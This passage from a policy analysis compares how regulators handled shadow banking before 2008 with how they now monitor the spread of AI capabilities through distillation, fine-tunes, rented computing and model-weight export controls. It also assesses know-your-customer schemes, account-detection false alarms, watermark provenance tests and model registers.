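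It is unclear whether a university puts a model on the market by uploading it to a site such as Hugging Face. The Act's definition includes supplying a model free of charge, but only "in the course of a commercial activity". Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, think an upload could qualify, because "commercial" in European product law can include professional work by non-profit bodies. The counterarguments are that occasional supply by charities and hobbyists doesn't count, and that research is not a product. Wernick and Meding want lawmakers or the Commission to settle the point. Until then, they advise researchers to release models for research use only, though they concede that this suits general-purpose models poorly.

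Whether a research exemption applies may hardly matter for most academic fine-tunes of language models. Training s1 took about one three-thousandth of the computation that would make a modifier a provider under the lowest threshold in the Commission's guidelines, so the researchers would have had no provider duties for a general-purpose model even without an exemption. The exemption matters more for a university that trains a large model from scratch.

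New York's original act did not treat accredited colleges and universities as large developers to the extent that they were doing academic research. If a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model and kept none, the recipient took on the developer's duties. A university that published a model's weights under an open licence would normally keep its rights, so people who downloaded them would not have taken on those duties under this clause.

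The amended exemption, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1426 Exceptions* (2026), covers both academic AI research at accredited institutions in New York state and Empire AI, a computing consortium of the state's universities. It has no clause on transfers. Few universities could afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which would cost about $140 million at the prices assumed earlier, so the exemption probably has little effect for now.

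Suppose a New York university did train such a model and published the weights. The training would be exempt if it counted as academic research. A start-up founded by the same researchers could then download the weights, fine-tune them lightly and sell the result. As under California's law, the start-up would probably not count as a frontier developer. The model could therefore reach commercial use without the university or the start-up having to report anything.

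## Whether regulators lacked information or chose not to act

New York's legislators wrote those exemptions deliberately, and an earlier version of the law had covered more. An activity can escape oversight because officials don't know about it, or because they know and leave it alone. Better monitoring helps only in the first case. The record is mixed on whether regulators missed the danger in shadow banking before 2007, though people who compare it with AI often assume they did.

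### What regulators could not see

Paech, who teaches financial law at the London School of Economics, writes in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* that "you cannot act on a risk you cannot see." He describes a shadow banking sector of some $60 trillion that worked almost entirely outside regulators' view. (The figure is presumably worldwide, since the estimate for the United States was about $22 trillion.) He concludes that governments have to impose reporting duties in advance to make such risks visible, and he thinks the same holds for AI.

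"Almost entirely" is an overstatement for conduits, because the Federal Reserve published the total of their commercial paper every week. It is closer to the truth for repo, where nobody had complete figures for the size of the market, the collateral or the lenders.

Supervisors also examined firms one at a time, which hid the risks that firms shared. Suppose five banks each borrow $20 billion overnight from the same group of money market funds. Each bank's supervisor sees a loan that the bank could probably replace. Only someone with all five sets of books can see that the banks would need $100 billion on the same morning if those funds stopped lending.

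When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, regulators also had no full record of who had insured its debt through credit default swaps. Estimates of the contracts outstanding ran as high as $400 billion, but net payments came to about $5.2 billion when the parties settled in October. Better records could have reduced market fear before the settlement.

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009 to investigate the causes of the crisis. It reported in 2011 that senior officials did not clearly understand the system they oversaw, largely because important markets were opaque, and that they had no overall plan when the panic came.

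### What regulators knew and allowed

Four federal regulators set the light capital charge for conduits in 2004, so they knew what conduits were and which banks backed them. Missing data therefore can't explain how they treated conduits.

Officials had also heard a general warning. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the IMF, presented his paper *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* at the Federal Reserve's annual conference in Jackson Hole. He argued that the way fund managers were paid encouraged them to take risks that earn a little in most years and lose a great deal in a rare bad one.

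For example, a hypothetical manager insures $100 million of debt for $2 million a year, with a 4 per cent chance each year of having to pay out the full amount. On average the business loses $2 million a year. But there is an 82 per cent chance (0.96⁵) of five years without a payout, in which case the manager appears to have earned $10 million through skill. Rajan added that managers copy each other, because few people blame a manager for losing money when everyone else does. Many would then try to sell at once, and he doubted that banks could supply the cash.

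Donald Kohn, the Federal Reserve governor who later co-wrote the study of the Flow of Funds, gave the official response at the conference. He thought the new instruments had made the system more robust by spreading risk. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called Rajan's premise largely misguided. Both men had heard the argument and disagreed with it, which is different from knowing about a danger and tolerating it. A supervisor also could not have learned from Rajan's paper which firms owed what to whom. Somebody is nearly always predicting a crisis, so it is easier to pick out the right warning afterwards.

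The Inquiry Commission's majority concluded that regulators had ample power in many areas and chose not to use it. For example, the Federal Reserve could have set standards for mortgage lending under a 1994 law, but did not adopt strong ones until July 2008. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could have made the large investment banks hold more capital. In September 2008 the SEC's inspector general reported that the agency's staff had seen warning signs at Bear Stearns, including high leverage and a concentration in mortgage securities, but had not acted to limit them.

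Only six of the ten commissioners endorsed the report, and the four who dissented were all Republican appointees. Three of them objected that American regulatory choices could not fully explain the crisis, because large banks had also failed in European countries with different rules. Their objection is a good reason to doubt that stricter regulators would have prevented the crisis, but it doesn't show that the regulators lacked the facts.

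Regulators lacked some of the data because of earlier policy decisions. In 2000 Congress exempted most credit default swaps from federal regulation, which is partly why nobody had a register of them in 2008. The Federal Reserve had stopped collecting its own small repo series because it thought the figures weren't worth the cost.

In *Fenceposts Without a Fence*, Di Lucido, Tabor and Zhang (2023) trace the history of the American regulatory perimeter since colonial times and suggest why officials so often leave known gaps open. While markets run smoothly, a firm that avoids the rules can offer cheaper or better services, which benefits its customers. Banks inside the perimeter complain about unfair competition and ask the government to regulate their rivals, much as Anthropic and OpenAI now do about those who distill their models. The rules tend to change after a scandal or crisis, and the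 changes often let existing firms continue under the old ones. Di Lucido and colleagues don't claim that this always happens. Two of them worked at the Federal Reserve and the Treasury when they wrote the paper.

Regulators missed a lot about repo and exposures across firms. More data would have helped them there, but it probably would not have changed the 2004 decision on conduits.

### New York's distillation clause

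Three American decisions on AI are recent enough that we can compare what officials knew with what they did. The clause on distillation in New York's original RAISE Act was deliberate. *NY State Has a New Frontier Model Bill*, a post by a supporter on the forum LessWrong, called it the biggest difference from earlier bills of this type.

The clause was narrower than it looks. It covered a student model only if its abilities were similar or equivalent to those of a teacher trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing, and if the student's own computing cost more than $5 million. At the prices assumed earlier, $5 million would buy about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. If that money had to be spent on the distillation itself, as Skadden reads the clause, a student with 32 billion parameters would have to train on about 19 trillion tokens of its teacher's text. That is four times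 the highest estimate for everything that five Chinese developers took from Claude in the September counts. However, the act's definition of "compute cost" suggests that the whole final training run might count, in which case a run the size of Kimi K2.5's, at about $8 million, would have passed the $5 million threshold.

Even then, the act placed duties only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that spent $20 million on one distilled model would have produced a "frontier model" but had no duties under the act until its sixth such model made it a "large developer". In June 2025 the blogger Zvi, in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, asked an OpenAI model how many existing models met the clause and got the reply that there were probably none, which is weak evidence but consistent with these figures.

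The repeal also removed two provisions that might have revealed more about distillation than the clause itself. The original New York State Senate text required large developers to describe how they would test whether a model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. It also made unauthorised use of a frontier model a reportable safety incident if it gave clear evidence of such an increase. A company that found thousands of fake accounts being used to copy its model's hacking skills might have had to tell the state. The amended act has no equivalent of either provision.

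Governor Hochul wrote in her approval message that the original bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) reports that she agreed to sign it on condition that the legislature then amend it, and that technology companies had pressed hard for changes. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed having similar laws in two large states. There was also federal pressure, as President Trump had ordered the Justice Department eight days before she signed to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

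None of these reasons is about distillation. Cooley notes that the new definition of a frontier model comes almost word for word from California's law, which never mentioned distilled models. The distillation clause probably disappeared because New York copied that text. Some of the changes work against the companies, since the new definition also drops the $100 million cost test and counts fine-tuning.

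New York's lawmakers could not plausibly have been unaware of distillation. O'Brien recalls that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said publicly in early 2025 that there was substantial evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models. OpenAI and Anthropic made similar accusations in February 2026, and the amendment became law on 27 March. Less than four weeks later, a House committee approved its distillation bill and the White House released its memorandum on the subject. In the lawmakers' defence, the accusations concerned Chinese laboratories that a state would struggle to reach, and the clause would not have covered most of them anyway.

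### The rule on foreign cloud customers

The federal government has known since at least January 2021 that it couldn't tell which foreigners were renting American computers. On the last full day of his first term, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and keep records on them, according to *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)* (Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues, 2021). That order was about malicious hacking, and President Biden added AI training in an October 2023 order.

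The Department of Commerce (2024) published its proposal for a know-your-customer rule on 29 January, three years after the first order. Cloud companies would have had to run a customer identification programme and report any foreign customer, including one who came through a reseller, who was training a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. If a Shanghai start-up had rented 2,000 chips in Virginia to train such a model, the department would have learned its name and what it was doing. The rule would have produced a record of part of the rental channel.

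Comments were due by 29 April 2024, but Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA archive of AI policy, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. A 2026 report on the milder Cloud Security Act described it as stalled.

The government seems to have given no public reason for leaving the rule unfinished, but there are two likely ones. The first is the burden it could impose, which lawyers at Fenwick warned about. Slack, Duffy and colleagues point out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that its definition of cloud products covered content delivery networks and domain name services, which help websites load and have little to do with training models. The second is that Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office,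 which removed part of the proposal's basis, though he did not revoke his own 2021 order at the same time.

This case partly fits both sides of the argument about shadow banking. Officials lacked the information and knew it, and they drafted a way to get it but didn't act on the draft. The government could therefore truthfully claim ignorance if someone later finds that a foreign laboratory trained a dangerous model in an American data centre.

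### The control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models and set worldwide licence requirements for chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes the aim as a "trusted technology ecosystem" that foreign adversaries could not enter. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

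The control left out most of the ways AI capabilities spread. King & Spalding notes that it excluded open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. It also didn't cover distillation, because selling a model's answers doesn't export its weights. And it relied on exporters applying for licences, which someone stealing the weights would not do.

The rule's most useful effect may have been on rented computing. When a Chinese company trains a model on an American cloud provider's machines, it receives the finished weights. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that the rule presumed certain cloud services would lead to an unauthorised export of such weights, which limited providers' freedom to sell those services to Chinese customers. This gave officials control over large rented training runs, despite the department's earlier opinion that renting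 was not an export. The rule would have covered only runs above 10²⁶ operations.

In May 2025 the new administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster records protests at the time from industry and American allies. National Law Review wrote soon afterwards that the cloud loophole appeared to have reopened.

The Bureau had planned to replace the rule with a "more streamlined framework", according to an official agenda quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the draft would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. The official notice included no explanation,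 and an administration official said only that the discussions had been preliminary.

The November 2026 rule deleted the category for model weights. In its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security says that the Diffusion Rule was never enforced and that the new text formalises the decision announced in May 2025. But the same department had decided not to enforce the rule, so the lack of enforcement doesn't explain why weights no longer needed a control. The protests Morrison Foerster mentions were about the Diffusion Rule as a whole, so the weights control, like New York's clause, may have been removed because of the provisions around it.

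The same November rule restricted large overseas rentals to Chinese companies, about 18 months after the presumption lapsed. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. This fits the pattern Di Lucido and colleagues found in banking, where officials had long known about a gap and acted on it once a scandal made it embarrassing.

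### Knowing about a channel and knowing its danger

In all three AI cases, officials knew that the channel existed but knew far less about how much capability passed through it or what harm would follow. Researchers still disagree about whether distillation is central to Chinese laboratories or merely convenient, and nobody has published a figure for total rented computing.

Bank regulators had less excuse in 2004. They knew roughly how much conduits had borrowed, and deposit insurance existed because funding long-term loans with short-term debt was dangerous. They underestimated the chance that this danger would reappear in a new form. An AI regulator who leaves a channel alone today may be making the same mistake, or may be right that little capability spreads through it. Better measurement could help settle which, so it would be more useful to an unsure regulator than it was to the officials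 who approved the conduit rule.

### Where the comparison fails

When a bank moves $100 million of loans to a conduit, the loans leave the bank's balance sheet and appear on the conduit's. Every debt is also some lender's asset, so statisticians can check one side against the other. Before the crisis, they couldn't identify all the repo lenders in the Flow of Funds accounts, but this check showed that some were missing.

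AI capability offers no such check. If ten firms distil a coding skill from one model, the original model is as good as before, so no account fails to balance and nothing alerts officials to the copies. Officials can add up loans to find the total debt, but counting the firms that have a hacking skill is less informative, because ten firms with the same skill don't have a skill ten times as great. Officials can also add up chips, operations and requests to a model, but these are inputs, and the s1 experiment showed that a small input can sometimes produce a large gain.

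AI also has nothing like a run, in which fear alone can bring down a borrower whose assets are sound. A downloaded model has no lenders and no repayment date. If people lose confidence in it, they stop using it, which doesn't force anyone else to sell assets.

Paech does see something similar in AI. A few firms supply the chips, cloud capacity and models that everyone else relies on, so trouble at one of them would spread to its customers. But that danger comes from dependence on a few suppliers, whereas diffusion gives many people the same ability. A hospital that can run an open model on its own machines is less exposed to a failure at OpenAI, though the same model may help someone attack the hospital.

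Without an equivalent of a bank run, AI may never have a day like 9 August 2007, when the danger of shadow banking became obvious to everyone. Investigators of the financial crisis could count defaults, trace guarantees and question the officials responsible. An attack that uses an AI model may leave no sign of which model it was, let alone whether its abilities came from distillation, a fine-tune or a rented data centre. Officials might therefore not find out whether they were wrong to ignore a channel or restricted one unnecessarily.

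Paech also notes that after 2008 financial supervisors could at least agree that they wanted stability. Governments that regulate digital technology also have to weigh privacy, competition, free expression and innovation, and they disagree about how much each matters. This makes it harder to call inaction a failure. Banks held capital of 8 per cent against loans on their own books, which gave regulators a fairly obvious standard for conduits, but legislatures have no similar standard for how much privacy to give up to learn who is renting chips.

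## What monitoring would have caught each channel

After 2008, governments built several systems to collect data that regulators had lacked, such as figures for the repo market. A fair test of each system is what it would have shown in 2006 and how long officials took to build it. For AI, the equivalent questions are who had the first sign of each channel and how long an authority took to act on it.

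### The yearly count of lending outside banks

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities across countries. It set out a framework for monitoring shadow banking in 2011 and has monitored the sector every year since. Its latest report, the *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025), covers 29 jurisdictions that produce over 90 per cent of world output.

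Officials first add up the assets of all financial firms other than banks, central banks and public institutions. They then pick out the firms that could suffer something like a bank run, which held $76.3 trillion at the end of 2024. Since 2013 they have sorted these firms by what they do, whatever their legal form. The last column of the table gives examples of what each group would have contained before the crisis. (Another $1.7 trillion fits none of the groups.)

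| Economic function | Assets at end of 2024 | Examples from 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Funds that investors could run on | $58.1 trillion | Money market funds |
| Lending that depends on short-term funding | $6.1 trillion | Finance companies |
| Securities dealing that depends on short-term funding | $4.9 trillion | Lehman Brothers, Bear Stearns |
| Insuring or guaranteeing credit | $0.1 trillion | Bond insurers |
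| Turning loans into securities | $5.3 trillion | Conduits |

Applied to 2006, the FSB's monitoring exercise would have grouped conduits, investment banks and money market funds together as businesses with the same weakness. Much of the underlying data was already public, so this grouping would have been the main benefit. But the figures would have come late. The FSB published its figures for the end of 2024 on 16 December 2025. On the same timetable, those for the end of 2006 would have appeared in December 2007, four months after BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from its funds.

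The FSB acknowledges gaps in its monitoring, the largest of which is private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and other nonbanks make directly to companies. Countries have no standard definition of it, and those that tried to measure it found about $0.5 trillion, while commercial estimates run from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. The countries that gave a breakdown did not include the United States. Most private credit funds also fall outside the FSB's $76.3 trillion measure because their investors can't withdraw at short notice. The FSB designed that measure around runs, before private credit had grown so much.

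Cross-border loans are another gap. National accounts show fairly well which domestic sectors owe money to each other, but they seldom show whether a foreign borrower is a hedge fund, an insurer or something else. The FSB's measure of leverage also leaves out exposure through derivatives and borrowing that firms move off their balance sheets through special purpose vehicles. Conduits were special purpose vehicles, so the latest figures miss much the same kind of borrowing as the old ones did.

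### Repo loans, one at a time

The Office of Financial Research (OFR), which Congress created within the Treasury in 2010, collects data on individual repo loans. It divides the American market into three parts. In tri-party repo, the Bank of New York Mellon settles the loan between borrower and lender. In cleared repo, a clearing house stands between them and takes on the risk that either one fails. In the rest, called bilateral repo here, the borrower and lender deal directly with each other.

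Officials have had data on tri-party repo since 2015 and on cleared repo since 2018. Uncleared bilateral repo still had no central source of data in August 2022, although it was probably a key source of borrowed money for hedge funds, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Non-centrally Cleared Bilateral Repo* (2022). The OFR adopted a reporting rule in May 2024. Broker-dealers began reporting that December and other large firms in July 2025, nearly 17 years after Lehman failed.

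The Office of Financial Research's *Sizing the U.S. Repo Market* (2025) then gave the first total based on actual transactions. The market averaged $12.6 trillion a day in the third quarter of 2025, of which $5.0 trillion was bilateral. The total was about $700 billion more than the previous estimate, in a Federal Reserve note (2025) that had called the market "surprisingly opaque". An article on the trade site Risk.net, *Opaque NCCBR market twice as big as regulators expected*, reports a larger gap for the bilateral part alone, so it presumably compares the new figure with an older guess.

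The size of the task does not easily explain the delay. Only firms with at least $10 billion of bilateral repo have to report, and the Office of Financial Research expected 40 of them to cover more than 90 per cent of the borrowing (*OFR NCCBR Supporting Statement*, 2024). By comparison, the small survey that the Federal Reserve dropped in 2006 went to 562 institutions.

Loan-by-loan reporting would have helped more in 2006 than any other system built since the crisis. It shows officials the two parties to each loan, the interest rate, the due date and the collateral. They could have watched mortgage bonds replace Treasury securities as collateral, found out which lenders Bear Stearns depended on, and noticed when those lenders began to insist on shorter loans. They would also have seen loans involving foreign lenders and hedge funds, because the American firm on the other side has to report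 them. Officials could not have learned from these reports that the mortgages were bad, but they could have identified the firms that would fail within a week if lenders began to doubt the mortgages.

### Reports from private funds

Advisers to hedge funds and other private funds file a confidential report called Form PF, which American regulators have used since 2012 to monitor funds' borrowing and exposures. Had the form existed in 2006, it would have shown which hedge funds had borrowed heavily to buy mortgage securities, and from whom. It would have revealed little about conduits or the investment banks' own borrowing.

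In February 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) agreed to collect more detail on private funds, starting in March 2025. *SEC, CFTC Delay Private Fund Reporting as Filing Pool May Shrink 43%* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that they have since postponed this four times, most recently to July 2027. In April 2026 they also proposed raising the filing threshold for advisers from $150 million to $1 billion of private fund assets. The number of filers would fall from 3,999 to about 2,280, but the share of assets covered would fall only from 96 to 94 per cent, because a few large managers hold most of the money.

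That looks like good value, but it would cut the share of hedge fund assets covered by the most detailed part of the form from 84 per cent to 74 per cent. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce has complained that the form "generates a lot of data at great expense", though the SEC warned that smaller funds may run short of cash earlier than large ones, or hold similar positions that are dangerous only in combination.

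Having the data somewhere in government isn't enough either. The Financial Stability Board divides its problems with nonbank data into availability, quality, use and sharing. In July 2025 it announced a trial limited to leveraged trading in government bonds, and planned to report by mid-2026. *FSB may need help on hedge fund blindspots* (Wood, 2026) reported in November 2026 that data-sharing rules were still hindering work on threats to those bond markets.

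### How long the AI signals waited

The table applies the same test to AI. Official action here means a rule, a listing or published guidance, so letters and investigations don't count. The delay runs from the earliest signal to that action.

| Channel | Earliest visible signal | Who held it | First official action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Unusual traffic to American models, late 2024 | Model developers, cloud companies, resellers | Joint advisory, September 2026 | At least 21 months |
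| Published fine-tunes | Stanford's Alpaca, March 2023 | Anyone who read about it | European guidelines on modified models, July 2025 | 28 months |
| Private fine-tunes in products | Companies' own records, date unknown | The companies | None | Still running |
| Rented computing | Bill in Congress on remote use of chips, July 2023 | Congress; providers held the customer records | US rule, November 2026 | 40 months |
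| Compute rental brokers (Megaspeed) | Suspicious activity, 2024 | Commerce Department; Nvidia held the sales records | Entity List, November 2026 | 23 to 34 months |
| Research access and mirrors | Public link to LLaMA's weights, March 2023 | Anyone who saw it | None | Still running |

In the case of distillation, about 14 months passed between the end of 2024 and February 2026, when Anthropic published its first counts, and another seven passed before the security agencies issued their advisory. (The White House memorandum of April 2026 came sooner but only promised guidance.) For the first two-thirds of this delay, the best evidence was in the companies' logs. Officials knew that something was happening, since Trump's AI adviser talked about it publicly in early 2025, and they could have asked for the logs.

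The late 2024 date may depend on hindsight, though. A developer can search old traffic for accounts it now knows to be false, but that traffic may have looked ordinary when it arrived.

The gap in oversight of rented computing was publicly known by October 2023, when *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) described it and cited the July bill as proof that lawmakers wanted to close it. When the rule finally came, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The January 2025 rule on chips and model weights would have cut the delay to 18 months if the government had enforced it.

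The Megaspeed case moved faster, partly because the legal standard was low. In late November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that any had occurred. Even so, the listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed.

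### Checking who rents the chips

Egan and Heim proposed that companies renting out computing power should have a know-your-customer duty like the one banks have. At the time, American cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips. Under the proposal, a provider would verify any customer who used more than a set amount of computation, keep records, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile drawn up by the government.

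The provider can measure the computation from its own bills. Suppose a customer rents H100 chips for a total of 5 million chip-hours, which would cost $10 million at the price assumed earlier. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that is

(5 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 7.1 × 10²⁴ operations

The provider can work this out without looking at the customer's data or code, so Egan and Heim think the scheme can work without giving up any privacy. They are right about the measurement, but the government would still receive the customer's name and spending, which is a real drawback for a start-up that wants to keep its plans secret. The scheme would also raise false alarms, since a drug company or a weather service can use as many chip-hours as an AI developer.

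A customer can also split the work among providers. If three providers each supplied a third of those chip-hours, each would see about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below a threshold of 5 × 10²⁴. Egan and Heim want providers to work together for this reason. Even then, small jobs would fall below the threshold. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on Claude's text, for example, took about a ninetieth of this customer's total.

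Location is the more serious limit. A scheme for American cloud companies would not have covered the Indonesian data centre where INF Tech trained its systems, or Tencent's Japanese supplier. To cover those, the government would have had to attach the duty to the chips when it licensed their export, much as the November rule now does. That would have been worth doing in 2023, because some Chinese developers seem to depend heavily on foreign data centres. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

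Identity checks are harder to apply to API accounts. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that a large training run usually belongs to one identifiable customer, whereas API traffic consists of huge numbers of small requests, many sent by programs. Monitoring each request also means reading what people ask, which is far more intrusive than counting their chip-hours.

### Pooling what the companies see

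According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese developers spread their requests across providers so that no single company sees enough to be suspicious. When one route is blocked, their software automatically switches to another. Some requests go through aggregators, services that offer many companies' models through a single account and hide details of the original user. The agencies want model developers, cloud companies and aggregators to compare what they see.

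Suppose four developers each investigate any group of linked accounts that sends more than a million requests a month. A distiller who sends 700,000 a month to each developer will not be investigated, though the total is 2.8 million. The developers could detect this by adding up their figures, but first they would have to work out which accounts belonged together. They could compare payment details, network addresses or near-identical questions, but each of these involves sharing information about customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

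The companies could share details only of accounts that one of them already suspects. This would protect most customers' privacy, but it would miss the distiller in the example, which never looked suspicious to anyone. A compromise might be to exchange coded versions of payment details, which match only when two companies hold the same ones, though this would miss a distiller who used a different card at each company.

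The agencies also suggest signs that each company can look for on its own, such as a new account that goes straight to its maximum usage, although a start-up's account does the same on the day it launches a product.

### A worked example of false alarms

Even a very accurate detector produces many false alarms when nearly everyone is honest. Suppose a company has 1,000,000 honest accounts and 3,000 abusive ones. Its classifier wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the honest accounts and catches 90 per cent of the abusive ones:

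honest accounts flagged = 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

abusive accounts flagged = 3,000 × 0.9 = 2,700

Of the 3,700 flagged accounts, 27 per cent are honest, so if the company closes every flagged account automatically, it cuts off 1,000 innocent customers. If there were only 300 abusive accounts, the classifier would still flag the same 1,000 honest ones, and they would make up most of those flagged.

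A second check helps a great deal, for example if staff review every flagged account, clear 95 per cent of the honest ones and confirm 90 per cent of the abusive ones.

| Situation | Abusive accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Honest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 abusive accounts, classifier only | 2,700 | 1,000 | 27% |
| 300 abusive accounts, classifier only | 270 | 1,000 | 79% |
| 3,000 abusive accounts, classifier and review | 2,430 | 50 | 2% |

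The review lets another 270 abusive accounts through but spares 950 honest customers, which seems a reasonable trade-off. It works less well if it makes the same mistakes as the classifier. For example, both might wrongly flag a translation agency that sends thousands of similar requests through a foreign network.

If the company ran the classifier every day and the errors fell on different people each time, it would flag nearly 3 per cent of honest accounts, or almost 30,000, within a month. In practice, the errors would tend to fall on the same customers, so fewer people would be flagged, but each of them more often. Pooling makes these errors more harmful, because a customer flagged by mistake cannot switch to a competitor that has received the same list.

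### Testing where a model came from

A provenance test examines the finished model instead of the customer. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one called PROSE, which hides a mark in a model's writing style. The owner chooses a subject, such as medical diagnosis, and a secret set of sentence structures for stating conclusions. The owner then fine-tunes the model on answers that use those structures, mixed equally with ordinary examples. The model's conclusions then repeat the same grammar even when the words vary.

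To test a suspect model, the owner asks it 100 new questions on the subject and counts the conclusions that fit the secret structures. Unmarked models fit by accident at most 2.95 per cent of the time, by the researchers' estimate. They wanted no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly accusing a model, and a standard statistical bound gives the number of matches needed:

100 × 0.0295 + √(100/2 × ln 1,000) ≈ 2.95 + 18.6 ≈ 21.5

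The researchers rounded this up to 22 and required more than 22 matches. The test found the mark in all 57 combinations of marked model and condition that they tried, and in none of the unmarked models. The mark survived compression, further fine-tuning and distillation. The test still flagged a student model when only 5 per cent of its training answers came from the chosen subject. A rival method failed to detect its own mark in a small Llama model when the researchers set the model to answer less randomly.

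These are impressive results from a few small models. The 1 in 1,000 figure is less solid, because it is based on how often the unmarked models the researchers happened to try matched by accident. An unrelated model whose normal style resembled the secret structures would match far more often than 2.95 per cent of the time, and asking it more questions would only make the false accusation look more certain. Even if the error rate were 1 in 1,000, testing the 200,000 text models on Hugging Face could produce 200 false accusations.

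The test intrudes very little on privacy, since the tester only has to ask the suspect model some questions. But the owner must plant the mark before anyone copies the model, so PROSE could not have identified students of the unmarked models that people were distilling in 2024. A match also shows only that one model descends from another, not whether the copier used false accounts, bought the text from someone else, or found it in a public dataset.

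For open weights, Sun and colleagues describe older methods that need no planted mark. HuRef compares the models' parameters, and REEF compares their internal activity. Both require access to the weights, so they can help trace a published fine-tune but not a rival's closed model.

### Registers of derived models

Governments could also ask companies which models they have built on. A register might list the original model, who modified it, roughly how much training they added and what the result is for. American officials would then have known about the Chinese models at Airbnb and DoorDash without a seven-month investigation.

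The main weakness of a register is that it depends on honest reporting. Someone who fine-tunes a model to help with break-ins will not register it, and a laboratory that has distilled Claude through false accounts is very unlikely to name Claude as the teacher. Most entries would be harmless ones from law-abiding firms. The register would still be useful for some purposes. For example, if researchers found a hidden flaw in one of Alibaba's Qwen models, officials could within a day warn every registered company that had built on it.

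The register would hold trade secrets, though little personal data, so it would probably have to be confidential, as Form PF is. Deciding who has to file is harder. In finance, a size threshold works well because the danger is roughly proportional to the money, and 40 firms can account for nearly all of a market. But a fine-tuned model that cost $1,000 to modify can be more dangerous than one that cost $1 million. A threshold based on the number of users would suit the register better, because the register is most useful for finding out who depends on a model, though such a threshold would make no sense for finding dangerous models.

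### Testing open models regularly

Capability tests directly measure what a model can do. If a tester finds that an open model can break into a hospital's network, it hardly matters at first whether the developer gave it that skill through distillation, reinforcement learning or rented chips. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some open models, including GLM-5.3.

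Doing this for every important release would be fairly cheap. Forty models a year, at an assumed $50,000 each, would cost $2 million. Nobody's privacy is at risk, because the tester works on a public file. Some results would be wrong. If the office tested each model for five dangerous skills, and each test had a 2 per cent chance of wrongly finding one, it would raise about four false alarms a year:

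40 × 5 × 0.02 = 4

But these mistakes do much less harm than closing an honest customer's account. A hospital that installs its updates early because of a false alarm loses a little time but is somewhat safer.

The opposite error, missing a dangerous skill, is worse, so the tests have to include the extra training that Casper and colleagues recommend. The tests miss private models entirely. They also come after publication, when nobody can recall the file. Defenders can learn from them that time has run out, but closed models are still a few months ahead, so testing those first would give an earlier warning.

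### Warnings that need legal power

Pooled detection would probably have given the earliest warning of distillation. The developers already had the logs and could close accounts without anyone's permission. If they had begun sharing their findings with each other and the government in early 2025, the advisory could plausibly have come a year sooner. They would have needed clearer protection from antitrust law, and a duty to report would have removed the temptation to keep quiet about paying customers. Provenance tests would have added evidence later, if developers had planted marks in time.

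Customer checks would have given early warning of large rentals, but only if the law required them, because a data centre has no commercial reason to investigate a tenant who pays. Registers also need a legal duty, and even then they would give little warning of deliberate misuse. Capability tests need no new legal powers if a model's weights are public, but testing a model before its release requires the developer's consent or a law, and an American law would not bind a developer in Beijing.

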